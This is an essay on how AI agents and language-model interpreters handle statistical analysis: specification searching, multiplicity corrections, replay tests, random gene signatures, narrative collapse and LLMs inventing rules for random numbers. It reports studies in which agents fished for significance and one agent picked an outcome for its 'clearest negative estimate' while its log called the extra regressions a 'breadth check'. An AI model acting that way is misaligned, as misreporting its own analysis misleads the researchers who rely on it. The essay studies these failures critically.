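Fixing the hypothesis reduces the analyst's freedom but still leaves many choices. Bertran and colleagues gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, and let them make the remaining choices. They ran 4,946 analyses with four language models on three questions, including whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players and whether people who watch more television news hold more consistent political views. On the television question, the estimates ranged from negative to positive because the agents used different numbers of control variables, chose different types of regression and pooled survey years differently.

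The prompts came in five versions. One described the hypothesis as implausible, and the most extreme one openly encouraged fishing for significance. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the second of these than with the first, depending on the dataset. An AI auditor rejected a third of all runs as invalid, including more than half of those with the fishing prompts. Excluding the rejected runs narrowed the gap but did not close it. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

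Some of this may already be out of date. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated a similar study, in which agents with pro- and anti-immigration personas analysed survey data. They reproduced the political slant with Claude Sonnet 4.6, but found none with Claude Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna. However, GPT-6-Luna also found significant effects in 97 of 99 trials where there were none. Newer models seem harder to sway with an opinion, but asking them for something compelling still sways them easily.

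The choices can also come before the analysis, while a language model is preparing the data. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, studied models that label texts for social scientists, for instance by political ideology. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and several prompts, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the reference labels led to a different one. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31 per cent of the time, more often by missing a difference than by producing a false one.

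That rate covers accidental errors. A researcher who wanted a particular answer could search for it, since at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses where the reference labels showed none. The wording of the prompt explained almost none of the variation in accidental errors, and no wording was reliably better than the others, but a researcher could still try several and keep the one that gives significance. An adjustment that counts only the regressions in the final script will miss this, because the script may contain just one.

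### Corrections that need no new data

A permutation test repeats the search on data with no real pattern to find. The analyst shuffles the yield column so that fields get each other's yields, runs the whole search again and records the smallest p-value. Suppose 30 of 999 shuffles produce a p-value at least as small as the smallest one in the original search. Counting the original as well, the corrected p-value is 31 in 1,000, or 0.031. The analyst doesn't need to know how many tests the engine ran, or how much they overlap, because every shuffled search includes the same tests.

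Shuffling assumes that the rows are interchangeable when there is no effect. If neighbouring fields share their weather and soil, or one field appears in two seasons, shuffling breaks up those resemblances and makes chance patterns look rarer than they are. The analyst must also repeat every step that depended on the yields after each shuffle. Software can repeat its removal of outliers a thousand times, but it can't repeat an agronomist's decision to concentrate on humidity after glancing at a plot.

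Multiplicity control adjusts for the number of tests instead of repeating them. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by that number. The false discovery rate procedure that Disco uses is less strict, but it limits the expected share of false patterns only across the list as a whole. If an engine reports 40 patterns at a false discovery rate of 5 per cent, about two should be false. If the interpreter then leads with the three most surprising patterns, the false ones may well be among them, because a surprising pattern was less likely to be real to begin with.

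These methods also assume that someone listed every test the analyst might have reported before looking at the data. Agents don't have such a list, so they count the tests they happened to run. Gunsilius and colleagues observed GPT-6.1-Sol doing this with data from David Card and Alan Krueger's 1994 study of minimum wages. The agent counted 26 analyses and raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70, so the result was no longer statistically significant. In reruns on parts of the data, its count ranged from 6 to 194. Across all the reruns it chose 129 different analyses, which means its original list was too short for a valid correction. Correcting for 38 analyses would have been enough to raise the p-value to 1.

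Agents also use their corrections inconsistently. In the simulated trials with no effect, GPT-6-Luna corrected 58 per cent of its significant findings, while the other three models corrected nearly all of theirs. No model ever reported the corrected p-value as the p-value of the finding it was asked for. The corrected p-value appeared at the opening of the written report for only 7 to 25 per cent of the significant findings, depending on the model. An interpreter given only the headline result would not receive the correction.

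Replay is Gunsilius and colleagues' own answer, and it relies on the fact that an agent, unlike a person, can start again with no memory of what it found. It has four steps:

1. The agent finishes its analysis and hands over the code and the p-value.
2. The researchers draw random subsamples of the data and run that code on each. They put the subsamples where the p-value is at least as small as the original in one pile, and the rest in another.
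3. They reset the agent and give it subsamples from both piles, one per run, with the original prompt.
4. At the end of each run, the agent states what it tested and judges whether this matches the original analysis.

If the agent picks the original analysis equally often in both piles, its choice didn't depend on how good the result looked, and the p-value can stand. If it picks the analysis more often when the result looks good, the p-value has to go up:

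corrected p = p × P(agent picks the analysis | result looks at least this good) ÷ P(agent picks the analysis)

In GPT-6-Luna's analysis of the minimum-wage data, New Jersey's increase raised employment by about three workers per restaurant, with a p-value of 0.025. On replay, the model chose the same analysis in 12.6 per cent of the favourable subsamples and 7.2 per cent of the others. If there were no effect, only 2.5 per cent of datasets would look this favourable, so the weighted average of the two rates is 7.3 per cent. The rate in favourable subsamples is 1.72 times that average, and multiplying the p-value by this ratio raises it to 0.043. After allowing for the limited number of replays, the upper bound on the p-value was 0.052, just above the 0.05 threshold for significance.

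Replay also detected selection that the agent denied. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked GPT-6-Luna for a finding on immigration and support for welfare, it tried six outcomes and chose one because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In its log, the agent described the extra regressions as a "breadth check". In replays, however, it was 2.4 times as likely to choose that analysis when the result looked as good as the original. Correcting for this selection raised the p-value from 0.012 to 0.030, so the finding remained statistically significant.

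In the trials with no effect, replay cut GPT-6-Luna's false positive rate from 98 to 5.1 per cent on simulated data and from 97 to 5.9 per cent on the real studies. A further test, which replaced the agent with a known selection rule, gave 4.2 per cent. Part of the reduction occurs because the method treats a result as not significant when no replay chooses the original analysis again, as happened in 19 of the 99 simulated trials. When the programme raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, the replay test detected an effect only 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for a test of employment specified in advance. Replay also needs a lot of computation. The real-data experiment took more than 24,000 agent runs to correct 102 p-values.

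The assumptions are also demanding. The agent has to behave on a subsample much as it does on the full data, choose the original analysis often enough to measure, and report accurately what it did. The prompt can't depend on the data, so a user can't read the first results and ask for another look. Gunsilius and colleagues also exclude data with dependence across time or space, which could easily include a table of neighbouring fields.

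### A real pattern with the wrong explanation

These corrections address only whether the search could have produced a pattern by chance. Cancer research has an example of what they leave open. A gene signature is a set of genes whose activity in a tumour predicts how the patient will fare. Researchers often derive one from a biological mechanism in the laboratory, find that it predicts patients' outcomes, and conclude that the mechanism matters in human cancer.

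Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, applied this argument to signatures that had nothing to do with cancer. One came from the effects of laughing after a meal, another from social defeat in mice and a third from the location of skin cells called fibroblasts. All three were significantly associated with breast cancer outcome. Venet and colleagues then compared 47 published breast cancer signatures with random sets of genes of the same size. Twenty-eight of the 47 predicted no better than the random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set.

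According to *Finding prognostic gene pairs for cancer from patient-specific gene networks*, Venet and colleagues' random signatures were associated with proliferation genes, which are active when cells divide. If the activity of many other genes rises and falls with cell division, a random handful will probably carry some information about how fast a tumour is growing. The signatures' association with patients' outcomes is then real rather than luck, and shuffling the outcomes would only confirm it. This is close to what Rubinov calls a circular analysis of knowledge, because the signature repeats something oncologists already knew.

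*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* objects that the three odd signatures had weak effects, roughly doubling the risk, and that Venet and colleagues tested them on only one group of patients. It argues that a signature that does well in one group by chance will fail in others. In its own test, signatures tuned by computer to one group until the risk ratio exceeded 20 were useless in other groups. This shows that a search can produce a signature that fits only the group it was tuned on, but it doesn't settle whether the laughter signature would fail elsewhere, because a signature that tracks cell division could go on predicting in any group of patients where division matters.

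Random signatures performed worse in pancreatic cancer. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports that, of more than five million random signatures, 1,138 were significant in each of three groups of patients, but none was significant in a fourth. Agreement between three groups is weak evidence if a search has picked out the signatures that agree, even though such agreement resembles replication.

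It is better to compare a signature with random sets of genes than with shuffled patients. *Significant random signatures reveals new biomarker for breast cancer* calculates an "empirical" p-value along these lines and finds that published cancer signatures outperform random ones. The comparison needs no new patients, and it would expose a signature that predicts no better than a random set of genes. Khang, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation crisis in artificial intelligence‐driven computational biology*, complain that AI studies in biology often omit negative controls of this sort.

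Even a signature that outperforms random genes may do so because it tracks cell division unusually well. To test the proposed mechanism, researchers would have to check whether the signature still predicts outcome among patients whose tumour cells divide at the same rate. A language model given only the laughter signature and its p-value has no reason to propose that test, and could easily write an explanation based on mood and the immune system.

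## Why a plausible explanation is not a test

A reader could easily believe an explanation of the laughter signature based on mood and the immune system. It would fit the patients' data and a fair amount of published biology. But cell division also fits the data, and however well the mood explanation reads, that doesn't count against cell division. The argument behind this has three premises and a conclusion:

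1. Several mechanisms that disagree about the cause fit the same data.
2. An interpreter asked to explain a pattern tends to return one of them.
3. The explanation reads about equally well whether or not its mechanism is the true one.
4. So a convincing explanation does not show which mechanism is true.

Any of the premises can fail. For example, a good experiment may rule out every mechanism but one. An interpreter may also describe the rival mechanisms, or write noticeably worse explanations when it is wrong.

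### Several mechanisms behind the same data

In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, McCormick (2026) points out that scientists rarely observe causes directly. They observe proxies, measurable things that tend to accompany the cause. Nineteenth-century doctors who blamed epidemics on miasma, or bad air, had excellent proxies, because smells, swamps and sewage all predicted outbreaks. Acting on the theory often improved health too, because it led people to clean up filth. But the germ theory fitted the same evidence, because the sewage that smelled also carried the germs. More records of smells and deaths would not have shown which theory was right. Deciding between them required evidence from cases where smells and germs did not occur together, such as comparisons between people with different water supplies.

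The crop table has the same problem. Low wind may amplify the benefit of humidity, or the calm, humid fields may have better soil. In McCormick's terms, the data identify the answer to a question about mechanism only if every mechanism compatible with the data and the stated assumptions gives the same answer. For example, a farmer may want to know whether planting a windbreak could raise the yield of a humid field. The answer is yes if wind is responsible and no if soil is, so the table doesn't identify the answer.

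### Narrative collapse

McCormick uses the term "narrative collapse" for turning a set of compatible mechanisms into one account that looks more settled than the evidence justifies. The account can be a single story, a ranked list or a polished synthesis. Listing humidity, wind and soil as contributing factors is still narrative collapse if the interpreter doesn't say that wind and soil are rival explanations and what evidence would decide between them. Scientists do this too, but language models make it fast and easy.

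McCormick's Proposition 3 shows what a single answer costs. Suppose two mechanisms would produce exactly the same data but give different answers to the farmer's question. An interpreter reads the data and answers "yes" with probability *p*₁ and "no" with probability *p*₂. These probabilities can't depend on which mechanism is true, because the data look the same either way. They also can't add up to more than 1. The interpreter is wrong with probability 1 − *p*₁ if the true answer is yes and 1 − *p*₂ if it is no. Those two error rates add up to at least 1, so the larger is at least one half:

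max(1 − *p*₁, 1 − *p*₂) ≥ ½

For example, an interpreter that answers "yes" nine times out of ten is wrong 10 per cent of the time if wind is responsible and 90 per cent of the time if soil is. By the same reasoning, the worst-case error rate with four mutually incompatible answers is at least 75 per cent.

This result describes the worst case, which tossing a coin achieves. It doesn't mean that half of all explanations are wrong. If soil were behind nearly all patterns of this kind, an interpreter that always attributed them to soil would nearly always be right. But its accuracy would come from background knowledge, which already belongs in the odds before the check. The proof doesn't depend on the interpreter being a language model, so it applies equally to an experienced agronomist who has only the table.

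McCormick doesn't measure how often language models reduce several possible explanations to one, and expects the rate to vary with the model, the prompt and the interface. The premise that interpreters tend to return one explanation is therefore based partly on how people build these systems. For instance, the sample result from Disco gives one explanation for the humidity pattern and no alternatives.

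There is some direct evidence that explanations can read well when they are wrong. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models work on two engineering tasks, compiler optimization and choosing settings for training machine-learning models. In the task where the models could observe little of the underlying process, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. Where they could observe more, their explanations were right 30 points more often than their actions succeeded, and they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it. The explanations were coherent in both tasks.

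Chacón Sartori borrows the philosopher Peter Lipton's distinction between "lovely" explanations, which are elegant and unifying, and "likely" ones, which are probably true. Training a model to write text that people find compelling may favour the lovely ones. But the results come from two engineering tasks, so they can't show how often this happens in agronomy or medicine. The combined 61-point swing is also an imprecise estimate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 33 to 91.

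### The pea-plant simulation

McCormick illustrates the problem with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed wrinkled green peas with round yellow ones and got only round yellow offspring. When he crossed those with each other, the next generation had about nine round yellow peas for every three round green, three wrinkled yellow and one wrinkled green. Mendel proposed that plants inherit shape and colour separately, and that round and yellow are dominant.

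McCormick's deliberately crude rival explanation ignores the parents and gives each pea two weighted coin tosses, one with a three-quarters chance of making it round and the other with a three-quarters chance of making it yellow. The chance of both is 9/16, and the other combinations have chances of 3/16, 3/16 and 1/16. This is exactly Mendel's 9:3:3:1 ratio, so counting more peas from this cross would never distinguish the explanations. A testcross, in which the round yellow hybrids are crossed with wrinkled green plants, would distinguish them because Mendel's rule gives a quarter of each type, while the coin tosses still give 9:3:3:1.

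McCormick then trained small neural networks to predict the offspring's appearance from the parents'. One condition used 6,000 simulated offspring of the hybrids crossed with each other, with no record of the type of cross. The other used four types of cross, with 1,200 offspring and a label for each type. McCormick trained 60 networks per condition, differing only in their random starting points, and used them all to predict the testcross. To measure disagreement, McCormick added up the differences between each network's four probabilities and the average network's, so zero would mean that all the networks made the same prediction.

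Disagreement among the near-optimal networks, whose prediction error was within 0.01 of the best, fell from 0.095 to 0.029 when the data included the type of cross. Among all 60 networks, it fell from 0.189 to 0.095.

The networks with labels had also trained on testcrosses, the type of cross that all the networks were tested on, while the networks without labels had not. The simulation therefore shows that the right experiment can settle a question, but it doesn't show how much the label alone contributes, and it didn't involve a language model.

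The average prediction is more worrying than the disagreement between networks. Without the other crosses, the near-optimal networks gave round yellow an average probability of nearly one half, while Mendel's rule gives a quarter. On the scale McCormick used for disagreement, that is an error of roughly 0.5, about five times the typical difference between networks. Their predictions were fairly similar but wrong, so anyone who compared them to check the answer would have been falsely reassured.

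A second simulation is closer to the crop table. It has 20 columns, two of them nearly identical, and the outcome depends mainly on one of those two and only slightly on the other. McCormick trained 22 models of three kinds, and all predicted new rows about equally well. But their predictions differed greatly when McCormick changed the less important column and held the rest fixed. Likewise, if humid fields are nearly always calm, a model can predict yields accurately and still be badly wrong about the effect of a windbreak.

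### Calibration, scale and simplicity

McCormick rejects the objection that this is ordinary uncertainty, which standard tools already handle. Engineers can calibrate a model, so that it is right 80 per cent of the time when it reports 80 per cent confidence, or train several models and compare them. McCormick argues that these methods measure uncertainty about predictions on the same kind of data. A forecast of crop yields can be perfectly calibrated without identifying whether wind or soil is responsible. Comparing models helps when it reveals a disagreement and the interface shows it to the user, but as the pea networks demonstrate, models can also agree and be wrong.

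Another objection is that larger models and more data will find the true mechanism. McCormick calls this partly right. Data from new environments, interventions or better measurements can rule out mechanisms, and large datasets often include some. But more data of the same kind can't, because the one-half bound holds for any sample size. A million more fields recorded in the same way would make the estimate for calm, humid fields extremely precise but wouldn't help rule out the soil explanation. A more capable interpreter would probably be better at thinking of the soil explanation and suggesting how to test it, but it couldn't determine the true mechanism from a table that lacks the necessary data.

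The third objection is that scientists can choose the simplest explanation that fits. McCormick agrees that this often works, but points out that it is an extra assumption. McCormick asks anyone who relies on it to say what they mean by simple, which rival explanations would remain without it, and what would prove them wrong. This matters in the pea example because the coin-toss explanation needs only the number three quarters and is therefore, by some measures, simpler than Mendel's.

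### Predicting a result and accommodating one

An interpreter explains a result it has already seen. Philosophers call this accommodation, which means building a hypothesis to fit the data. In a prediction, the hypothesis fits data that played no part in building it, even if the data are old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a nineteenth-century dispute about which counts for more. William Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts a surprising result can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill thought such successes were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar".

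Patrick Maher's coin example makes a good case for prediction. One person watches 99 tosses, recites the results and adds that the next will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Most people would trust the forecast of heads only from the second person. Reciting known results is no evidence of a reliable method, but the odds against guessing 99 tosses correctly are about 6 × 10²⁹ to 1, so the second person almost certainly has one.

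Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method doesn't guard against overfitting. In their example, Penny builds a theory on part of the data and predicts the rest, while Annie builds one on all of it. Anyone who can examine both theories can ignore that history and score them directly. The Akaike criterion, for instance, takes the logarithm of the probability of the data under a model's best-fitting version and subtracts the number of adjustable parameters. Three extra parameters therefore improve the score only if they raise the log-probability by more than three. If nobody knows what the theories are or how they were built, Penny's successful predictions are evidence that she didn't overfit.

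An interpretation in prose is hard to score in this way, because it isn't clear how many adjustable parameters there are in "low wind amplifies the benefit of high humidity", or in the other explanations that the language model could have given for other patterns. So a reader has to rely on how the interpretation was produced, and the language model produced it after the results were known, as Annie did with her theory.

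John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought that people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have other grounds for it, and that those grounds are what support it. Colin Howson gives a counterexample to the view that data can't support a hypothesis built from them. If you draw a large number of tickets from an urn of black and white ones and 30 per cent are black, the draws strongly support the hypothesis that about 30 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black.

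Dellsén (2025) argues in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that accommodation has an advantage too, because nobody can have faked the data to fit a hypothesis that came later. This is some reassurance about the crop table, but it doesn't help us choose between explanations of it.

A severe test, in Mayo's sense, is one that a claim would probably fail if it were false. This idea explains why evidence used to build a hypothesis sometimes supports it and sometimes does not. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, Mayo (1996) describes the investigation of the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Investigators found an identification number on a mangled piece of a van's chassis and within a week had used it to find the man who rented the van. The evidence they used to build their hypothesis was also good support for it.

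The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Mayo's diagnosis with a simpler case, in which a teacher adds up a class's exam scores and reports the average. Crucially, a false average would not fit the scores, even though the method sounds circular because its result will fit whatever the scores are. By contrast, a study that searches many details of infant care for correlations with later personality traits will probably find some by chance.

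An interpretation can contain both kinds of claim. "Fields in this subgroup averaged 8.7 tonnes" is like the class average, because anyone can check the arithmetic. "Low wind amplifies the benefit of high humidity" is more like the infant-care correlations. If the engine had reported dry, windy fields instead, the interpreter would presumably have explained that too. Researchers can test this by giving it random patterns to interpret.

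Hitchcock and Sober objected that Mayo defines severity differently in the two kinds of case. Mayo (2008) defended the criterion in *How to Discount Double-Counting When It Counts*, arguing that the two versions belong to a single idea. Rubin (2025) notes a more basic difficulty, that the difference between exploratory and confirmatory analysis has no agreed formal definition. None of these positions does much to support the wind explanation. Even if Keynes is right and timing is irrelevant, the soil explanation fits the table equally well, so preferring wind would require some reason other than its fit to the table.

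John Worrall's account of accommodation seems the most useful for interpreters. He says that data used to fill in a detail of a theory support the completed theory only if there is independent support for the theory's core. When light from a sodium lamp passes through two slits, it makes bright and dark bands. A physicist can calculate the light's wavelength from them, but the calculation assumes that light is a wave. In the same way, an interpreter can use the crop table to estimate how much the wind matters, but the estimate assumes that wind is the cause.

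Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) argue in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* that most successes on held-out data, which a defender of the engine could cite as predictions, are really accommodation. They trained a neural network to detect breast cancer metastases in tissue images from one Dutch hospital. Given one image with a metastasis and one without, it ranked the metastatic one higher 98 per cent of the time on new slides from the same hospital, and 94 per cent of the time on slides from another hospital, which stained its tissue differently.

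Pizzochero and Ratti count success on new slides from the same hospital as accommodation because those slides share all their regularities, including the staining, with the training slides. That seems too strong, since a network that had only memorised its training slides would have failed on the new ones. But they are right that a network relying on the hospital's own procedures would have done just as well, so only the result from the other hospital is evidence against that possibility. Held-out rows from the same crop table are like slides from the same hospital, so success on them can't rule out the soil explanation.

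### When agreement and disagreement both count in favour

In their benchmark of the Discovery Engine, Foxabbott and colleagues reanalysed data from five published studies. For each dataset they presented one pattern and compared it with earlier research.

| Data | Pattern | Comparison with earlier research |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis C | More infections when the liver enzyme AST is in the top 20% and another enzyme, ALP, is between 50 and 66 units per litre | Disagrees: ALP was linked to infection only above 120 |
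| Concrete | Lower strength with little blast furnace slag and an aggregate-to-cement ratio between 9.9 and 11.1 | Agrees with established materials science |
| Climate beliefs | Less belief in climate change among people with low trust in science in high-risk countries | Agrees with some studies from Canada and Australia |
| Ozone | Higher levels in warm climates with a lot of "nitrous oxide" in the air | Agrees with known chemistry |
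| Hearing loss | Less hearing loss among middle-aged people with low blood lead or high vitamin E intake | Agrees with the original study and other work |

In four cases, Foxabbott and colleagues offer the agreement as support. In the hepatitis C case, they say that the disagreement points to "a potential unknown interaction" between the enzymes. Each reading is reasonable alone, and the wording is cautious. But if agreement means the engine is right and disagreement means it may have found something new, no result would count against a pattern. Every pattern then passes, real or not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

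AST alone could explain the hepatitis C pattern. Hepatitis C is known to raise AST, so patients with high AST should have more infections at almost any level of ALP. The reported test compares the subgroup with all patients, so this effect could account for its small p-value. A test of the interaction between AST and ALP would compare patients with equally high AST and different levels of ALP.

The agreements are also weaker than they look. The hearing-loss pattern matches the original study, but both come from the same survey, so that match isn't independent, although Foxabbott and colleagues also cite separate work. The Canadian and Australian studies found more scepticism in high-risk areas within each country, whereas the engine's pattern compares whole countries. The ozone explanation sounds plausible even though "nitrous oxide" is probably a slip for nitrogen dioxide. The chemistry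 Foxabbott and colleagues cite concerns the nitrogen oxides that help form ozone near the ground, and nitrous oxide isn't one of them.

Foxabbott and colleagues also say that the engine returned many interesting patterns for each dataset. They don't say how they chose the one they show, so readers can't tell how often the others agreed with earlier research.

A more serious problem with the concrete example is that Foxabbott and colleagues treat a possible explanation as established without testing it first. The original study predicted compressive strength with a typical error of 3.26 megapascals, and the engine's neural network had an error of 0.28. They first write that the network "may be capturing more complex relationships". In the next paragraph, they write that it "has learnt to represent patterns" that the earlier model missed, and use this to explain why the two models rank the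 important ingredients differently.

An improvement of that size should make people suspicious. If samples of one concrete mix appear in both the training and test data, the network could recognise the mix. The error could also be in different units, because the engine rescales numbers automatically. Suppose the engine divided the strengths by their standard deviation, and that this was 15 megapascals. An error of 0.28 would then be 4.2 megapascals, which is worse than the published result. Foxabbott and colleagues don't report testing for either possibility. The result would also be doubtful if two samples from the same batch of concrete typically differ by more than 0.28 megapascals, because the network would then be predicting strength more precisely than anyone can measure it.

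The paper doesn't attribute any of these sentences to a language model, so they are evidence of how researchers interpret an engine's output. A language model may do better or worse.

### Whether explanations help a reader judge a model

If explanations carried information about when a prediction is right, they should help a reader judge it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this on forecasts of one French household's weekly electricity use. A predictive model made 60 forecasts, and SHAP values showed how much each input contributed to them. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned these values into short written explanations, of a kind that had scored between 4 and 4.8 out of 5 for quality in an earlier study. The same two language models then made 2,730 judgments in five experiments, with and without the explanations.

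The judges first had to say whether the error in a forecast was small, medium, large or very large. They were right 42 per cent of the time with the inputs, SHAP values and accuracy statistics, and 39 per cent when they also had the explanation. In another experiment, some judges got an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy was 45 per cent with no explanation, 48 per cent with the right one and 46 per cent with the wrong one, and the differences were not statistically significant. Average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81, 3.95 and 3.90 respectively. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence depends on the presence of text and not on its content. The data fit that conclusion, but the effect is small, and the increase in confidence with the wrong explanations narrowly missed statistical significance.

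The explanations also made no significant difference when judges had to predict how a forecast would change with different inputs, or when they had seen explanations only in earlier examples. These results are limited evidence that explanations don't help, because a study with 60 forecasts could have missed a modest benefit. The judges could also barely do the task, which makes an improvement harder to detect. Since 29 of the 60 errors were medium, a judge who always answered "medium" would have scored 48 per cent, at least as well as the judges did in any condition.

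Lukassen and colleagues got their clearest result from corrupted data. They changed the household's past consumption figures to be too low for winter weeks and too high for summer ones, then asked judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges caught 30 per cent of the bad forecasts without explanations and only 15 per cent with them. The explanations described the influence of the corrupted numbers as though they were correct.

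The explanations also made judges more willing to accept good forecasts, raising acceptance from 95 to 98 per cent. A verdict of "reliable" was already weak evidence that a forecast was good, and the explanations weakened it further, lowering its likelihood ratio from about 1.4 (95 to 70) to about 1.2 (98 to 85).

People and newer models might respond differently from these judges. The explanations also covered why a model made a forecast, a narrower question than why a pattern exists in the world. Still, the judges could see the numbers, and they did worse at spotting bad forecasts after reading a fluent account of those numbers.

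### "It is only a hypothesis"

Developers can reply that the explanation is meant to give researchers an idea to investigate, not to serve as a test. McCormick accepts this, and says that models can be valuable for generating hypotheses even when they get the mechanism wrong. Evidence that only narrows down the possibilities can also guide research or justify provisional action, as long as people label it correctly.

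The defence works for a system that presents its explanations as guesses, but not for the summary of the crop table, which calls the interaction the "strongest driver" of yield. The Discovery Engine's "hypotheses" label applies to patterns, not explanations, so an untested explanation can appear beside a tested pattern and seem more credible because of it.

Even a properly labelled hypothesis affects what researchers do next. They can't test everything, so they may naturally start with the patterns that have convincing explanations. If false patterns get such explanations nearly as often as real ones, this is not much better than choosing at random. A single explanation can also lead researchers to overlook better ones. An agronomist who reads only about wind may plan a trial of windbreaks and never measure the soil.

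McCormick proposes that every claim about a mechanism should come with its assumptions, the remaining rival explanations and at least one observation that would rule it out. For the crop table, if low wind amplifies the benefit of humidity, humidity should raise yields less on windy sites than on calm ones, even where the soil is the same. If soil is responsible, calm, humid fields should yield no more than other fields with equally good soil. An agronomist could test both predictions and might rule out at least one of the explanations.

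## Whether the model declines to explain noise

The simplest way to find out whether an interpreter would explain a fluke is to give it null inputs. These are random, shuffled or decoy outputs for which the right answer is that there is nothing to explain. The calculation with 100 patterns assumed that the interpreter would find a convincing story for 90 per cent of the false ones. Researchers can use null inputs to measure this rate.

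For the crop table, the test could go like this:

1. Shuffle the yield column, as in a permutation test, and run the engine. Any pattern it reports is a fluke.
2. Mix these patterns with the ones from the real table and remove anything that would give away which is which.
3. Give the interpreter one pattern at a time, with the same prompt, and let it answer that there is nothing to explain.
4. Count how often it explains each kind of pattern, and how confident it is when it does.

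In step 2, the tester has to withhold the p-values from the interpreter or choose real and shuffled patterns with similar p-values. Patterns from a shuffled table will mostly have larger p-values, so an interpreter given the p-values could sort the patterns by those alone, without considering what the patterns mean.

The rates at which the interpreter explains real and shuffled patterns give the likelihood ratio of an explanation. If it explains 95 per cent of real patterns and 10 per cent of shuffled ones, the ratio is 9.5, so an explanation multiplies the odds that a pattern is real by that amount. The interpreter declines to explain 5 per cent of real patterns and 90 per cent of shuffled ones, so a refusal divides those odds by 18.

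Some patterns from the real table are also flukes. If only 20 in 100 are real, the interpreter explains 19 of those and 8 of the 80 flukes, or 27 in all, compared with 10 in 100 shuffled patterns. The ratio of 27 to 10 is only 2.7, although the interpreter explains real patterns 9.5 times as often as flukes. Researchers can avoid this problem by using inputs with a known right answer, such as number series they built from a rule, or genes that biologists have already grouped by function.

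### Rules for random numbers

For *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) built 724 series of whole numbers. Some followed a simple rule, such as adding 8 each time. Others followed a rule except for one number that was off by one. Another 200 had no rule; they were random, though in half of them each number was larger than the last. The researchers showed five numbers from each series to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview Thinking, and Meta's Llama 3.3, and asked each model to "explain the regularity" in one sentence.

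In a preliminary trial with the random series 2, 33, 9, 25, 51, GPT-4.1 answered that the rule was to alternately add 31 and subtract 24. This rule fits the first three numbers but not the fourth. In the main experiment, o3 and o4-mini came up with rules based on atomic numbers, football players, tarot and telephone country codes.

When asked to explain the regularity in a random series, the models answered on average that it was random only 12.8 per cent of the time. Because that request implies that there is a regularity, Ishikawa and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sentence allowing the models to answer that the series was random, and the average rose to 75.8 per cent. Under both prompts, every model found the rule in every series that went up by a constant amount. The likelihood ratio of an explanation, comparing these series with random ones, is therefore 100 divided by the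 percentage of random series that the model explained.

| Model | Called random series random, first prompt | Same, with permission | Likelihood ratio of an explanation, first prompt | Same, with permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 83% | 1.05 | 5.9 |
| o3 | 28% | 87% | 1.4 | 7.7 |
| o4-mini | 14% | 93% | 1.2 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17% | 30% | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% | 1.0 | 7.1 |
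| Average | 12.8% | 75.8% | 1.15 | 4.1 |

One sentence in the prompt made a very large difference for four of the models and very little for Gemini. Without that sentence, an explanation was almost no evidence that a rule existed.

Even the ratios in the last column are higher than a discovery system would get, because its engine passes on the noise that looks most like a pattern. The random series that always increase are closer to that kind of noise, because they look orderly at first glance. When the models were allowed to call these series random, they still explained 64 per cent of them on average, for a ratio of only 1.6. The right null inputs for an interpreter are therefore the best results of a search through shuffled data, not patterns generated at random.

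Permission to decline also has a drawback. Under the first prompt, no model called a series random when it followed a rule with one number off by one. With permission, o4-mini did so for 59 per cent of the series in which the gaps between numbers grew steadily except for that one error. Ishikawa and colleagues count this as an acceptable answer, since such a series has no clear rule. A researcher with real data would probably disagree, because measurements nearly always contain errors and a rule that holds for all but one number is still useful to know.

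Sometimes a rule for a random series fits. Given 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, o3 answered that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 each time and those in even positions rise by 24. This is correct, but only two numbers are in even positions, and any two numbers differ by some amount. The only coincidence is that 86, 59 and 32 are evenly spaced, which happens in about 1 in 200 random series, and there are many other kinds of rule to try. Ishikawa and colleagues score the answer as a success because it doesn't contradict the numbers. The rule is still wrong as an account of where the numbers came from, and checking it against the same five numbers would never reveal that.

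The researchers used o3 to grade all 3,620 answers given under the first prompt, after a trial in which it misjudged whether an answer was acceptable in only one of 21 cases. It rejected 48 of its own 100 answers about random series, and the researchers conclude that o3 gives rules that it can identify as wrong. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the grading prompt stated how each series was produced and the first prompt did not. Still, checking a rule against five numbers takes only arithmetic, so a few lines of code could have caught many of these errors before anyone read them.

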